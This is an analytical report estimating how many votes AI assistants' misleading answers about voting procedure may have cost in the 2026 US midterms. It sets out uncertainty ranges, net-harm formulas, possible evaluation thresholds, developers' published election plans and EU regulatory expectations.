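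Local election officials can misstate rules too, especially on unusual questions. A fair comparison would send the questions that auditors ask assistants to a sample of election offices, by email and phone, and score the replies with the same categories. It would also have to record unanswered questions and late replies, since an assistant answers at once and a correct reply from an office doesn't help the voter if it arrives after the deadline.

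### What a correct answer is worth

Ash and colleagues directly compared a chatbot with an official source, though on ballot measures rather than voting procedure. They built BallotBot on one of OpenAI's smaller models and had it draw its information from California's voter guide. They then randomly assigned participants to use either the chatbot or a digital version of the guide, and asked them questions about a measure on the November 2024 ballot.

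The chatbot helped most with detailed questions. Participants who used it were 18 percent more accurate on questions that required reading further into the guide, and 10 percent faster. The chatbot made no difference to accuracy on basic questions, which the opening of the guide answered. Chatbot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

If the same pattern holds for voting procedure, an assistant adds little for someone who only wants the election date, and its advantage over an official page is greatest for conditional rules, such as what someone who recently moved must do. Assistants also make the most errors on questions about these rules, so both the benefit and the harm are concentrated there. However, BallotBot had an easier task than an ordinary assistant because the researchers had already chosen the right source for it.

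The gains in knowledge did not last. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored about the same on a similar quiz. This matters less for voting procedure, because a voter who learns a deadline can act on it the same day or write it down.

The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 730 people in each group and turnout near 75 percent, the margin of error on the difference is more than 4 percentage points, even if everyone completed the final survey. The comparison group also had the official guide, so the result does not show how much a correct answer would help someone who would otherwise have had no information.

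That value should be highest where lacking a single fact could keep a person from casting a vote that counts. Same-day registration, for example, works only for people who know about it or go to the polls anyway, and Hill's survey found that most do not know about it. Most settled voters, by contrast, would have voted whatever the assistant told them.

### Net harm

Net harm is the number of votes lost with assistants minus the number that the same people would have lost without them. Three more quantities are needed to express it:

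- s is the share of people asking an assistant who would otherwise have consulted another source.
- a is the share of answers from those other sources that are misleading.
- h is the average number of votes lost per person when someone gets no answer instead of a correct one.

If a misleading answer from another source costs fₐ votes on average, then:

**Net harm = N × q × [e × f − s × a × fₐ − (1 − s) × h]**

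The first term in the brackets is the loss from the assistant's errors. The second is the loss that other sources would have caused. The third is the loss among people who would not have looked anywhere else, which an assistant can prevent by answering them correctly. The result is positive if assistants cause a net loss of votes and negative if they cause a net gain.

The values in this example are invented. If 1,000 people ask an assistant, 5 percent of its answers are misleading, and each misleading answer leads to an average of 0.08 lost votes, the assistant's errors lead to 4 lost votes. Without the assistant, 850 of these people would have used another source. If that source misleads 3 percent of them, with the same average loss, they would have lost about 2 votes. The other 150 would have looked nowhere, and if h, the average number of votes lost per person without an answer, is 0.01,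 they would have lost 1.5. The assistant's net harm is then about half a vote per 1,000 people, rather than 4. If h were 0.03, those 150 people would have lost 4.5 votes, and the assistant would save about 2.5 votes on net.

The sign of the result therefore depends heavily on s and h, which are harder to measure than the assistant's error rate. An assistant adds little for someone already reading the deadline page on an official site, but it may greatly help a new voter who would have given up after one confusing page, even if it is sometimes wrong.

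The value of fₐ may also differ from f. Readers of an official page can usually see which state it covers and when the office last updated it, so they may notice that it is out of date. An assistant's answer often shows neither. But a friend's mistake can be just as hard to detect, and people may be less likely to check what a friend tells them because they trust the friend.

A small net harm can also hide large losses for some groups. Assistants could prevent lost votes among English speakers in states with stable rules but cause them among Spanish speakers in states that have just changed their rules. Adding the two effects together would show little or no harm, even though the people who lost their votes would not benefit from the votes saved elsewhere.

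## A worked estimate of the votes lost

Most of the evidence on assistants comes from 2026, so the November 2026 midterm is the best election for a full calculation. The League of Women Voters cites the University of Florida Election Lab's preliminary estimate of 124.3 million ballots. Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats' Blue Wave* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that 49 percent of eligible Americans voted. Together they imply about 254 million eligible voters. Both figures are early estimates, so a round N of 250 million is precise enough. "Eligible" is used here as in UF Election Lab's *2026 General Election Turnout* (2026), which counts all adult residents, minus non-citizens and people barred from voting by a felony conviction, plus eligible citizens overseas.

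With the central estimate of 5 percent for q, 12.5 million people asked an assistant a procedural question. If each asked one question and 5 percent of the answers were misleading, 625,000 people received a misleading answer. If everyone had asked three unrelated questions, the number of votes lost would be nearly three times as large.

### An average vote-loss rate

The earlier estimates of d are for particular errors and range from 8 percent for a wrong polling place to 52 percent for people wrongly told late in the campaign that registration has closed. Averaging them requires assumptions about how common each error is. The table keeps the mix used earlier for u, in which half of misleading answers are discouraging, and uses a guess to split that half in two.

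| Error | Share of misleading answers | u | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly says the voter cannot register or vote | 1/6 | 0.81 | 26% |
| Wrongly requires an extra document or step | 1/3 | 0.81 | 3% |
| Registration deadline too late | 1/6 | 0.65 | 23% |
| Mail-ballot deadline too late | 1/6 | 0.43 | 23% |
| Wrong polling place | 1/6 | 0.54 | 12% |

The 26 percent is based on the assumption that half of the people told they cannot register ask early enough to register anyway. The 3 percent is low because most voters already have the document or can easily complete the step, as the Texas surveys suggest. The 23 percent for late registration deadlines is an average of 34 percent in most states and about 5 percent in states with Election Day registration. The figure for wrong polling places includes votes lost when officials reject provisional ballots.

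Weighting each d by the number of people still misled gives an average of 14 percent. The average could reasonably be as low as about 5 percent, if four-fifths of the errors concerned documents and the rest concerned addresses, or as high as about 40 percent, if nearly all of them concerned registration and reached voters shortly before the deadline or the election.

Under these assumptions, one-sixth of misleading answers wrongly say that a person cannot register or vote, and these answers cause more than a third of the lost votes. Errors about documents are twice as common but cause less than a tenth of the lost votes.

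### The central estimate and its range

Multiplying the central estimates gives:

**L = 250 million × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 37,000 votes**

The number of votes lost per misleading answer, f, is the product of the last three factors. It is about 0.06, or one lost vote for every 17 misleading answers.

Five of the six factors are very uncertain. Using the low end of every range gives about 340 lost votes, and using the high end gives 1.08 million. Neither total is credible, because each requires all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction by about as much as their ranges allow. If each range has a 5 percent chance of being too high and the factors are independent, the chance that all five true values lie below their ranges is about one in 3 million. Other combinations could also produce a total as low as 340, but the overall chance of a total that low is still only about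 one in 2,400.

A better method gives the values inside each range more weight than the ends. It assumes that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and that the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so 2 percent is as far from 4 percent as 4 percent is from 8 percent. The scale suits an estimate made by multiplying factors, because doubling any factor doubles the result. The midpoint of a range on this scale is the square root of the product of its two ends.

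| Factor | Range | Central estimate | Logarithmic midpoint | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q, exposure rate | 2–10% | 5% | 4.5% | 16% |
| e, misleading-answer rate | 1–15% | 5% | 3.9% | 46% |
| r, reliance rate | 30–90% | 60% | 52% | 8% |
| u, uncorrected share | 45–80% | 70% | 60% | 2% |
| d, vote-loss rate | 5–40% | 14% | 14% | 27% |

Multiplying N by the five midpoints gives the median, about 19,000 votes. The true total is equally likely to be above or below it.

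The width of the interval comes from the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm:

**σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

The divisor is 3.29 because 90 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. For e, σ is ln(15) ÷ 3.29, or 0.82. Because the factors are independent, σ² for L is the sum of the five factors' σ² values. That sum is 1.46, so σ for L is 1.21. Dividing and multiplying the median by exp(1.645 × 1.21), or about 7.3, gives a 90 percent interval of 2,600 to 139,000 votes.

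This method gives r about a one-in-40 chance of taking an impossible value above 100 percent. Removing those cases would barely change the result.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

The mean of this distribution is about 40,000 votes, twice the median, because the possible large losses pull the average up. The true total is as likely to be seven times the median as a seventh of it, but using the median as the estimate would miss about 115,000 lost votes in the first case and overstate the loss by only about 16,000 in the second. There is only about a 27 percent chance that the true total exceeds the mean.

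Multiplying the central estimates gave 37,000, close to the mean, because most of them are also averages, and the product of the averages of independent factors equals the average of their product. The mean is the right figure for comparing the expected harm of different assistants, while the median is a better estimate of how many votes were probably lost in 2026.

### What drives the uncertainty

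The misleading-answer rate accounts for nearly half of the variance, and the vote-loss rate for more than a quarter. If e were known to be exactly 3.9 percent, the interval would narrow to between 4,500 and 82,000 votes. Knowing u exactly would hardly change the interval.

Part of the uncertainty about e comes from deciding which errors to count. De la Fuente and colleagues found that some responses answered the question correctly but added an unrelated false statement. They note that such a statement could still confuse voters and cause them to lose their vote. But voters are less likely to act on an aside than on the answer itself, so treating both as equally misleading may make L too high.

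Nobody has measured u, and it contributes little to the variance only because its estimated range is narrow. A more sceptical set of ranges shows how much such judgements affect the estimate. Suppose N is 240 million, q is 1 to 10 percent, e is 1 to 12 percent, r is 10 to 60 percent, u is 20 to 80 percent, and d is still 5 to 40 percent. Multiplying the low values gives 24 votes, and multiplying the high values gives about 553,000. The median is 3,600, with a 90 percent interval of 370 to 36,000 and a mean of 9,600.

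That median is about a fifth of the earlier one, mostly because of r and u, which together lower it by a factor of three. The sceptical range for r starts at 10 percent, which would be right if only people who report high confidence in AI relied on its answers. Browsing records and experiments suggest that many more do, so the higher ranges are better supported. But a reader who trusts the surveys more than the experiments could reasonably prefer the lower total.

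### The loss compared with turnout

The central estimate of 37,000 lost votes is 0.03 percent of the ballots cast in 2026, or one in every 3,400. Even a loss of 139,000 would be about one in 900. The central estimate is about a third of the roughly 104,000 mail ballots that officials rejected for lateness in 2024, when turnout was higher.

A loss of this size is too small to detect in turnout totals. The League of Women Voters puts 2022 turnout at approximately 112 million, so about 12 million more people voted in 2026, an increase more than 300 times the central estimate of votes lost. Rounding turnout to 49 percent can introduce an error of up to half a percentage point, which for 250 million people is 1.25 million votes, more than the upper end of the interval. High turnout in 2026 is therefore no evidence that assistants' errors were harmless.

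### Checking against studies of turnout

Studies of moved polling places are a partial check on the last three factors. Their results include people who ignored the change, looked up the new address or read a notice in time, so the results are closer to f than to d.

Using such a result as d would count reliance and correction twice. Multiplying 625,000 misleading answers by the 1.85-point fall in overall turnout in Los Angeles County gives about 11,600 lost votes. Multiplying again by 0.6 for reliance and 0.7 for missing corrections would wrongly reduce the estimate to about 4,900.

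The estimate for wrong addresses still includes some of this double counting, because its d is based on the drop in in-person voting in Los Angeles. This has little effect on the total, since wrong addresses account for only about 11 percent of the estimated loss.

With the sceptical ranges, f at the midpoints is 1.4 percent, which looks reassuringly close to the 1.85 points. With the main ranges, it is 4.4 percent, more than twice as high. Neither comparison proves much, since most misleading answers in the assumed mix have nothing to do with polling places. For wrong addresses alone, the calculation is:

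**f = 0.6 × 0.54 × 0.12 ≈ 3.9%**

This is about twice the overall fall in Los Angeles and somewhat more than the 3.03-point fall in in-person voting there. A higher figure is plausible because election offices do not send notices correcting an assistant's mistakes. But the agreement is partly circular because d for wrong addresses comes from the same study. Studies not used in the calculation found overall losses ranging from about half a point in six states to seven points in Vestal, New York, a range wide enough to be consistent with an f several times too high or too low.

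As another possible check, the experiment with a "cancelled" mock election suggests a loss of 5 votes per 100 recipients, or about 31,000 votes for 625,000 misleading answers, but the result depends on five students. The wider bounds for false beliefs and messages, 1 to 30 lost votes per 100 misleading answers, give a range of about 6,000 to 190,000 lost votes.

All of these checks start from the same 625,000 misleading answers. They could show that f is badly wrong, but they provide no information about q or e, which together account for more than 60 percent of the variance.

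### When many voters get the same wrong answer

The formula gives the correct average loss even if errors are not independent between voters, but the actual loss can vary much more when they are not. Suppose 1,000 people in one state ask about the same deadline, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, about 50 people are misled, and the number is almost always between 35 and 65. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 are misled and a 95 percent chance that nobody is. With an f of 0.06, the average loss is three votes in both cases, but in the second case the loss is 60 votes one time in 20 and zero the rest of the time.

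Real errors fall between these extremes. Five of six assistants gave the same outdated deadline for fixing a signature in Arizona, so switching to most other assistants would not have helped voters there. But de la Fuente and colleagues found that the same model sometimes got a point right in one response and wrong in another.

When AI assistants share a data source, errors can become less frequent, but each one can reach more users. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both use voting information from Democracy Works. If Democracy Works listed the wrong polling place for one county, ChatGPT and Claude users could receive the same wrong address on the same day.

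Factors can also rise and fall together during a campaign. Suppose three-quarters of questions come early, when e is 4 percent, u is 60 percent and d is 10 percent. The other quarter come just before a deadline, when those rates are 8, 90 and 40 percent. Multiplying the averages of the three rates gives 5.9 lost votes per 1,000 questions, before allowing for reliance. Calculating each period separately gives 9.0, about 50 percent more. Most of those losses come from the late questions, because more of the answers are wrong and there is less time to correct them.

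The people who rely most on assistants may also have the fewest other sources of information. If r and u are both 90 percent for half of users, and 30 and 50 percent for the other half, the averages are 60 and 70 percent. Multiplying those averages gives 42 percent as the share of people who rely on a misleading answer they get and remain misled, but the true share is 48 percent. The estimate of u may also be too low, because u covers only people who relied on the answer, while the estimate draws on evidence about the general public, such as how many Californians read their voter guide.

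The uncertainties in the factors may also be correlated. If voters mostly ask about complicated rules, both e and d are probably higher than their central estimates. A correlation of 0.5 between the two on the logarithmic scale would leave the median at 19,000 votes but widen the interval to 1,900–193,000 and raise the mean to about 51,000. Other correlations could narrow the interval. For example, if people check less as assistants become more accurate, a low e would tend to come with a high r.

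### Could the errors change a result?

Spread evenly across the 435 House districts, 37,000 lost votes would be about 85 per district. If those votes would have split 60 to 40 between the two parties, the margin in each district would change by 17 votes. At the top of the 90 percent interval, the same split would change it by 64. Almost no House race is that close, so an evenly spread loss would be very unlikely to affect control of Congress.

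Errors are more likely to change the result of a small election. Suppose a candidate for mayor wins by four votes in an invented town with 20,000 eligible voters. At the central rates, 1,000 residents ask an assistant about voting, 50 get a misleading answer and about three lose their vote. The errors changed the winner only if the losing candidate lost at least five more votes to them than the winner did. If the errors are independent and each lost vote was equally likely to be for either candidate, the chance of that is about one in 180, and the chance that the errors prevented a tie is about one in 64.

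Errors are unlikely to change the winner in one such town, but many local elections take place on the same day. Across 100 towns with the same population and four-vote margin, the chance that errors had changed at least one winner would be about 43 percent.

A shared error makes the risk much greater. Suppose the town has a college and its state allows Election Day registration. Shortly before the election, 300 students ask whether they can still register, and there is a 5 percent chance that the assistant wrongly tells all of them that registration has closed. With the rates for this error, f is 0.6 × 0.81 × 0.26, or about 0.13, so 300 wrong answers would result in about 38 lost votes. If 70 percent of the students supported the losing candidate, that candidate would lose about 15 more votes than the winner, enough to reverse the result.

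The average loss from this error is only about two votes, because the error has a 5 percent chance of happening. But the chance that it changes the winner is nearly one in 20, compared with one in 180 when errors are independent. The example uses the average d of 26 percent. If all 300 students asked too late to register by the false deadline, d would be 52 percent and the loss would double.

Local elections may also get less protection from assistants' developers. De la Fuente and colleagues observe that partnerships such as those with Democracy Works prioritize major national elections and do too little for primary, local and off-year contests. A spring town election could therefore have both a higher error rate and a smaller margin than a November midterm.

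*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* suggests that AI-generated information could decide close races. That claim covers everything voters might learn about candidates, including information that changes their minds. Procedural errors alone could decide only extremely close races, unless the same error reached a large group of voters who mostly supported one candidate.

### Which voters bear the loss

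An average loss of 37,000 votes among 250 million eligible people is about 15 per 100,000, but the risk for new voters and recent movers could be far higher. Suppose again that they are a fifth of eligible voters and ask two-thirds of the questions. If d is 19 percent for them and 4 percent for settled voters, the average is still 14 percent. New voters and movers would then account for about 90 percent of the lost votes, or 67 per 100,000 people, compared with fewer than two per 100,000 among everyone else. Those two values of d are invented, but a large gap is likely because settled voters have less to lose from a wrong answer.

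Differences in trust could widen the gap between groups. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll in which 31 percent of voters under 35 and 37 percent of voters of colour, including nearly half of Black voters, thought AI-generated information was at least as accurate as information from candidates. These groups were also more likely to expect to use chatbots, so both q and r may be higher for them. However, candidates have a reason to present themselves favourably, and someone who trusts a chatbot more than a campaign advertisement may still check a deadline on an official site.

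For people who ask in Spanish, the data are enough to estimate a loss rate but not a national total. With a central e of 7.5 percent and the other factors unchanged, 100,000 Spanish-language users would lose about 440 votes, compared with 290 for as many English-language users. Reliance may also be higher in Spanish because the answers give users less to check. In responses to leading questions about election controversies, de la Fuente and colleagues found that one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources, compared with about 3 percent of English ones. If reliance (r) were 70 percent rather than 60, the loss would be about 510 votes per 100,000 users.

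A national total would require knowing how many people use Spanish to ask AI assistants about voting. The number of Hispanic voters can't replace that figure because many of them use assistants in English. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish for its October survey, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, but the 427 people who used chatbots for election information are too few for a precise estimate by language.

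Each percentage point of users who asked in Spanish would represent 125,000 people and about 550 lost votes, roughly 180 more than if their answers had been as good as those in English. If 5 percent of users asked in Spanish, the national total of lost votes would rise by only about 900. The effect could still be large in particular places. De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong correlation between the share of a state's population that speaks Spanish and the completeness of its Spanish answers, so the answers are not reliably better in states with many Spanish speakers. Pennsylvania had the highest share of complete and accurate answers in English, at 82 percent, but its share in Spanish was only 57 percent.

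## From estimated harm to evaluation thresholds

A developer has to decide how accurate an assistant must be before it answers voting questions. An evaluation threshold is the highest misleading-answer rate at which a tested assistant still passes. A developer or regulator can derive this threshold from the harm estimate by capping the total number of votes lost, setting the confidence an assistant needs before it answers directly, or comparing the assistant with the sources voters would otherwise use. Depending on the method, the threshold ranges from about 0.01 percent to several percent.

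### A budget for lost votes

A loss budget is the largest number of votes that assistants' errors may cost in one election. Since L is N × q × e × f, a budget implies a maximum error rate:

**maximum e = budget ÷ (N × q × f)**

With the central estimates, 12.5 million people ask an assistant and f is about 6 percent, so each percentage point of misleading answers leads to about 7,400 lost votes. Keeping the loss to 100 votes therefore requires a rate of no more than 0.014 percent, or one misleading answer in about 7,400. With the sceptical ranges, 7.6 million people ask and f is 1.4 percent, so each percentage point leads to about 1,050 lost votes and the limit rises to about 0.1 percent. The central estimate of e for 2026 is 5 percent, about 50 times that higher limit.

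The figure of 100 votes is arbitrary. A budget of 5,000 would allow a rate of 0.7 percent with the central estimates and 4.8 percent with the sceptical ones.

If every assistant has to meet the same rate, each one's share of the budget is proportional to its use. If each company instead had its own budget of 100 votes, ChatGPT's limit would be about seven times stricter than Claude's, because about seven times as many adults use it, assuming both groups ask about voting equally often. That would concentrate effort where errors reach the most people, but users of small products would get less protection.

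A developer that set its own budget would be deciding how many other people's votes to put at risk. Public bodies already make a similar decision about the machines that count ballots. VotersUnite, an advocacy group critical of how the government tests those machines, quotes the standard that federal law adopted, which sets a target of one error in 10 million ballot positions (places where a voter can make a mark) and a maximum of one in 500,000 during testing.

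According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems*, a committee of the Election Assistance Commission helps draft the current guidelines with support from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the public and two advisory boards comment, and the commissioners vote. Laboratories accredited by the commission then test each system. A similar process for assistants would let accountable officials choose the budget while technical staff estimated f. It would have to move faster, though, because the commission has adopted only three versions of its guidelines since 2005, and developers replace their models within months.

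The commission has no such role yet. OpenAI supports a Senate bill that would require the commission to issue voluntary guidelines on AI, but the guidelines would be for election offices, not for the companies that build assistants.

### When to answer and when to refer

A loss budget applies to an assistant's average performance. A rule for single answers has to weigh what the voter gains from a direct answer against what she loses if it is wrong. Let B be the gain from a correct direct answer and H the loss from a wrong one, both compared with only sending the voter to an official site. If the assistant's chance of being right is c, answering is better when c × B is greater than (1 − c) × H, which means when:

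**c > H ÷ (H + B)**

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose the same rule for testing language models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues would state a confidence target, t, in each question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The other scores would stay the same. At a target of 90 percent, the penalty is nine points, which equals the ratio of H to B above.

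Kalai and colleagues think that penalties should ideally reflect real-world harm, but they call this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. Voting procedure is a narrower case, and the harm formula already measures the loss in votes. Let g be the average number of votes lost per person when an assistant only refers people instead of answering them correctly. Then B is g, H is f − g, and the rule becomes:

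**c > 1 − g ÷ f**

With an f of 0.06 and an assumed g of 0.006 votes lost per referral, the required confidence is 90 percent. If g is only 0.001, the required confidence rises to 98 percent. Nobody has measured g, which depends on how many people follow the link, find the right page and understand it.

An assistant can also answer a question and refer the voter to an official source in the same reply. If two-thirds of voters used a prominent official link, f would fall to about 0.03. With g still at 0.006, the required confidence would be 81 percent, so the assistant could reasonably answer more questions directly.

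The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. The researchers told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the credit rose, but all four scored below zero when the credit was equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, so they would have done better by answering nothing. Later models have replaced all four, but the result is a reason to test an assistant's confidence before relying on it.

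Scores improved when each model had to answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. That check would catch an invented polling place that changes between attempts, but not an error that a model repeats, such as an expired deadline from an old state web page.

Training can also make a model more cautious. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to follow a confidence target that the user states in the prompt. As the target rose from 10 to 90 percent, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still about nine points below the highest target. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about voting questions.

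He and colleagues explain why earlier attempts at this training failed. The usual method samples a group of answers to a question and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. When a group contains only two different rewards, this rescaling gives the model the same signal whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. He and colleagues dropped the rescaling and kept the largest penalties from dominating the later stages of training.

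For voting questions, a developer could add a rule that does not depend on the model's confidence. For instance, the assistant could answer questions about recently changed laws only when it has current official data, and otherwise refer the voter elsewhere.

### No worse than the alternative

A more lenient standard requires only that an assistant lose no more votes than its users would have lost without it. Setting net harm to zero in the earlier formula gives:

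**maximum e = [s × a × fₐ + (1 − s) × h] ÷ f**

Here s is the share of users who would have consulted another source, a and fₐ are that source's equivalents of e and f, and h is the loss per person from having no answer. With the invented values used earlier (s of 85 percent, a of 3 percent, h of 0.01, and 0.08 for both f and fₐ), the assistant passes if e is 4.4 percent or lower. Raising h to 0.03 raises that limit to 8.2 percent.

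Whether an assistant passes depends on which alternative the evaluator chooses. Almost any assistant would fail when compared with a well-kept state website, but many would pass when compared with a neighbour's memory of the last election. The evaluator would also have to measure a, which nobody has done for election offices. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between an assistant with a 5 percent error rate and an office with a 3 percent rate requires asking each about 1,500 questions. Asking both the same questions would reduce that number, but election offices would still have to answer many emails.

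The method can also preserve existing inequality. If Spanish-speaking voters have worse alternatives, an assistant could give them worse answers than English speakers and still pass. An evaluator could avoid this by using the English-language alternative as the standard for both languages.

### Weighting errors by severity

All three methods so far count every misleading answer equally, although a wrong polling place and a false statement that registration has closed do very different amounts of harm. The earlier estimates of r, u and d give a weight for each kind of error.

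| Error | Votes lost per 1,000 such answers |
|---|---|
| Wrongly says the voter cannot register or vote | 126 |
| Registration deadline too late | 90 |
| General election date too late | 81 |
| Mail-ballot deadline too late | 59 |
| Wrong polling place | 39 |
| Wrongly requires an extra document or step | 15 |

An evaluator multiplies the number of errors of each kind by that kind's weight and adds the results. Suppose one assistant makes 50 errors per 1,000 questions, each time telling the user to provide an unnecessary document, while another makes 20, each time wrongly telling the user that registration has closed. The expected loss is 0.7 votes for the first assistant and 2.5 for the second, so ranking them by error rate alone would favour the more harmful one.

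These weights are national averages, and some should vary by state. Answers that give too late a registration deadline lead to about 133 lost votes per 1,000 answers in a state without same-day registration, but about 20 where people can register at the polls. The weights are also based on the same reliance rate for every error. The true rates probably differ, but no study gives them separately.

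The harm from a wrong answer also depends on when people ask. Wrongly saying that registration has closed causes about 253 lost votes per 1,000 answers to people who ask too late to register by the false deadline, twice the average in the table. More people also ask near the election. If procedural questions increase tenfold, as election conversations with Claude did between mid-October and Election Day, and each error causes twice as many lost votes, the same error rate causes 20 times the daily loss. Keeping the daily loss constant would require an error rate one-twentieth as high.

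More referrals do not always achieve this. A voter with two hours left before the polls close has little time to search an official site, so g also rises near a deadline. If f doubles from 0.06 to 0.12 while g rises from 0.006 to 0.02, the confidence needed for a direct answer falls from 90 to 83 percent. Daily tests and answers taken directly from current official data are more useful safeguards in the last days before a deadline.

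### How many test questions a threshold needs

A strict threshold is useful only if a test can show that an assistant meets it. If an assistant's true rate of misleading answers is e and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ e. An evaluator who finds no errors in n answers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

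Showing that the error rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 answers without an error, and showing that it is below 0.014 percent takes about 22,000. De la Fuente and colleagues' audit had 150 ordinary English answers per model, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the rate was below 2 percent.

Requiring zero errors also fails many good assistants. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error. A larger test can allow some errors. With 30,000 answers and up to 20 errors allowed, the same assistant would pass about 92 percent of the time, while an assistant exactly at the limit would pass less than 5 percent of the time. Generating 30,000 answers would cost about $5,250 at the 17.5 cents per answer that GPT-5.5 cost in the 2026 audit. Working out the correct answers and grading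 the responses would cost more.

Graders also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail one correct answer in 500, even a perfect assistant will have a measured error rate of 0.2 percent, twice the limit. Each apparent error therefore needs a second check against the law or with the election office.

The calculation also assumes independent errors, but errors about voting tend to cluster. When a test has m answers to each question and the correlation between errors on the same question is ρ, the number of answers it is really worth is:

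**effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Asking 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they give as much information as about 545 independent answers. Finding no errors would then show an error rate below 0.55 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent answers would show. Adding new questions therefore gives more information than repeating the same ones.

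An assistant can also pass nationally while doing badly in one state or language. Confirming a rate of 0.1 percent separately for 50 states in two languages would take 300,000 clean answers, about twice the total in the largest 2026 audit, which covered seven products. Statewide rules would take less work. At 60 rules each, the 50 states and the District of Columbia have 3,060 rules, few enough to check every one instead of a sample. There are too many polling places to check by hand, but software could compare an assistant's answers with official lists.

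Data sources shared by several AI assistants need their own tests. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) describes how the nonprofit supplies Google's AI products with data it collects from state and local administrators, including polling places and drop-off locations. ChatGPT also uses the nonprofit's data. If ChatGPT and Google's products give the same address, that is weak evidence that the address is right, because both may have copied it from the same database.

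### What developers have published

None of the election plans that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published for 2026 gives an accuracy rate for voting answers or a score that a model must reach before release.

Anthropic reports the most test results. Its main election test used 300 harmful requests, such as asking Claude to write election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as asking for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or about one failure. In simulated attempts to use the models for influence operations, the figures were 94 and 90 percent. These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and helps with legitimate ones, not whether its voting information is accurate, so a model that gave voters outdated deadlines could still get a perfect score.

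In 2024, Anthropic described a more relevant kind of test. Outside experts asked its models questions, such as which forms of identification Ohio voters can use, wrote down the correct answers and judged the responses for accuracy. The experts found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave outdated information about registration and voting requirements. Repeating that test on a fixed set of questions and publishing the error rate would provide most of the information needed to set a threshold.

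OpenAI says its Democracy Works data is live across languages in the United States, which could narrow the gap between English and Spanish answers, but it gives no results by language. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced that Google would add official polling places and registration deadlines to its AI summaries, its AI Mode search and the Gemini app. Good data should reduce errors, but only a test of the finished product shows whether the assistant picks the right record for the voter's address and circumstances.

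Other companies had published less by the summer. In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Meta's election statement did not mention safeguards for its AI assistant, that Microsoft had not updated its commitments from the previous cycle, and that xAI had no clear election policy. Perplexity's election information hub from 2024 was no longer active.

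### What European regulators expect

The European Union comes closer to requiring a threshold but has not set one. The election guidelines of the European Commission (2024) apply to very large online platforms and search engines. They recommend that providers of generative AI set performance metrics that include the factual accuracy of answers about elections, monitor those metrics continually and act when necessary. They also recommend using official information where possible, warning users about errors and directing them to authoritative sources.

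The guidelines let companies set their own numerical targets. The Commission does ask them to use measures of success that are specific, measurable and tied to a particular election, and to review afterwards whether they met them. It also recommends publishing a version of that review. A company could follow these recommendations with a very lenient target, but it would at least have to choose one, and outsiders could criticize that target.

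For several years no chatbot was large enough to fall under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large online services. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT became the first on August 31, 2026, after passing 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). These include assessing and reducing risks to electoral processes, and the Commission can investigate the relevant systems directly (CADE, *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*).

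The risk assessment is legally required, but the accuracy metric is only recommended. The Commission could still ask OpenAI what error rate it accepts and how it tests for errors. The rules protect elections in Europe, so American voters would benefit only if OpenAI applied the same standard in the United States.

The guidelines also recommend that the company agree on a procedure for incidents during an election and test it in advance. Such a procedure would complement a threshold, because an assistant that passed in September can give wrong answers in October if a court changes a deadline. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that in late 2025 the Commission was preparing its own protocol for incidents and crises.

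### Objections to a numerical limit

Because voting is a right, a budget of 100 lost votes can look like permission to disenfranchise 100 people. Few people would accept an election office that planned to turn away 100 eligible voters because that number was within its limit.

A limit on accidental errors is different from a plan to turn people away. No available policy reduces the loss to zero, since an assistant that refuses to answer also leaves some people without information they need. The limit for voting machines likewise sets a maximum error rate for a test without making any miscounted vote acceptable. The objection does show how a developer could misuse a budget. A developer that learns of a wrong deadline should correct it at once, even if the expected loss is well within the budget. Votes saved in one state also don't help a person who lost her vote in another, so limits should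 apply separately to each language and state wherever the data allow.

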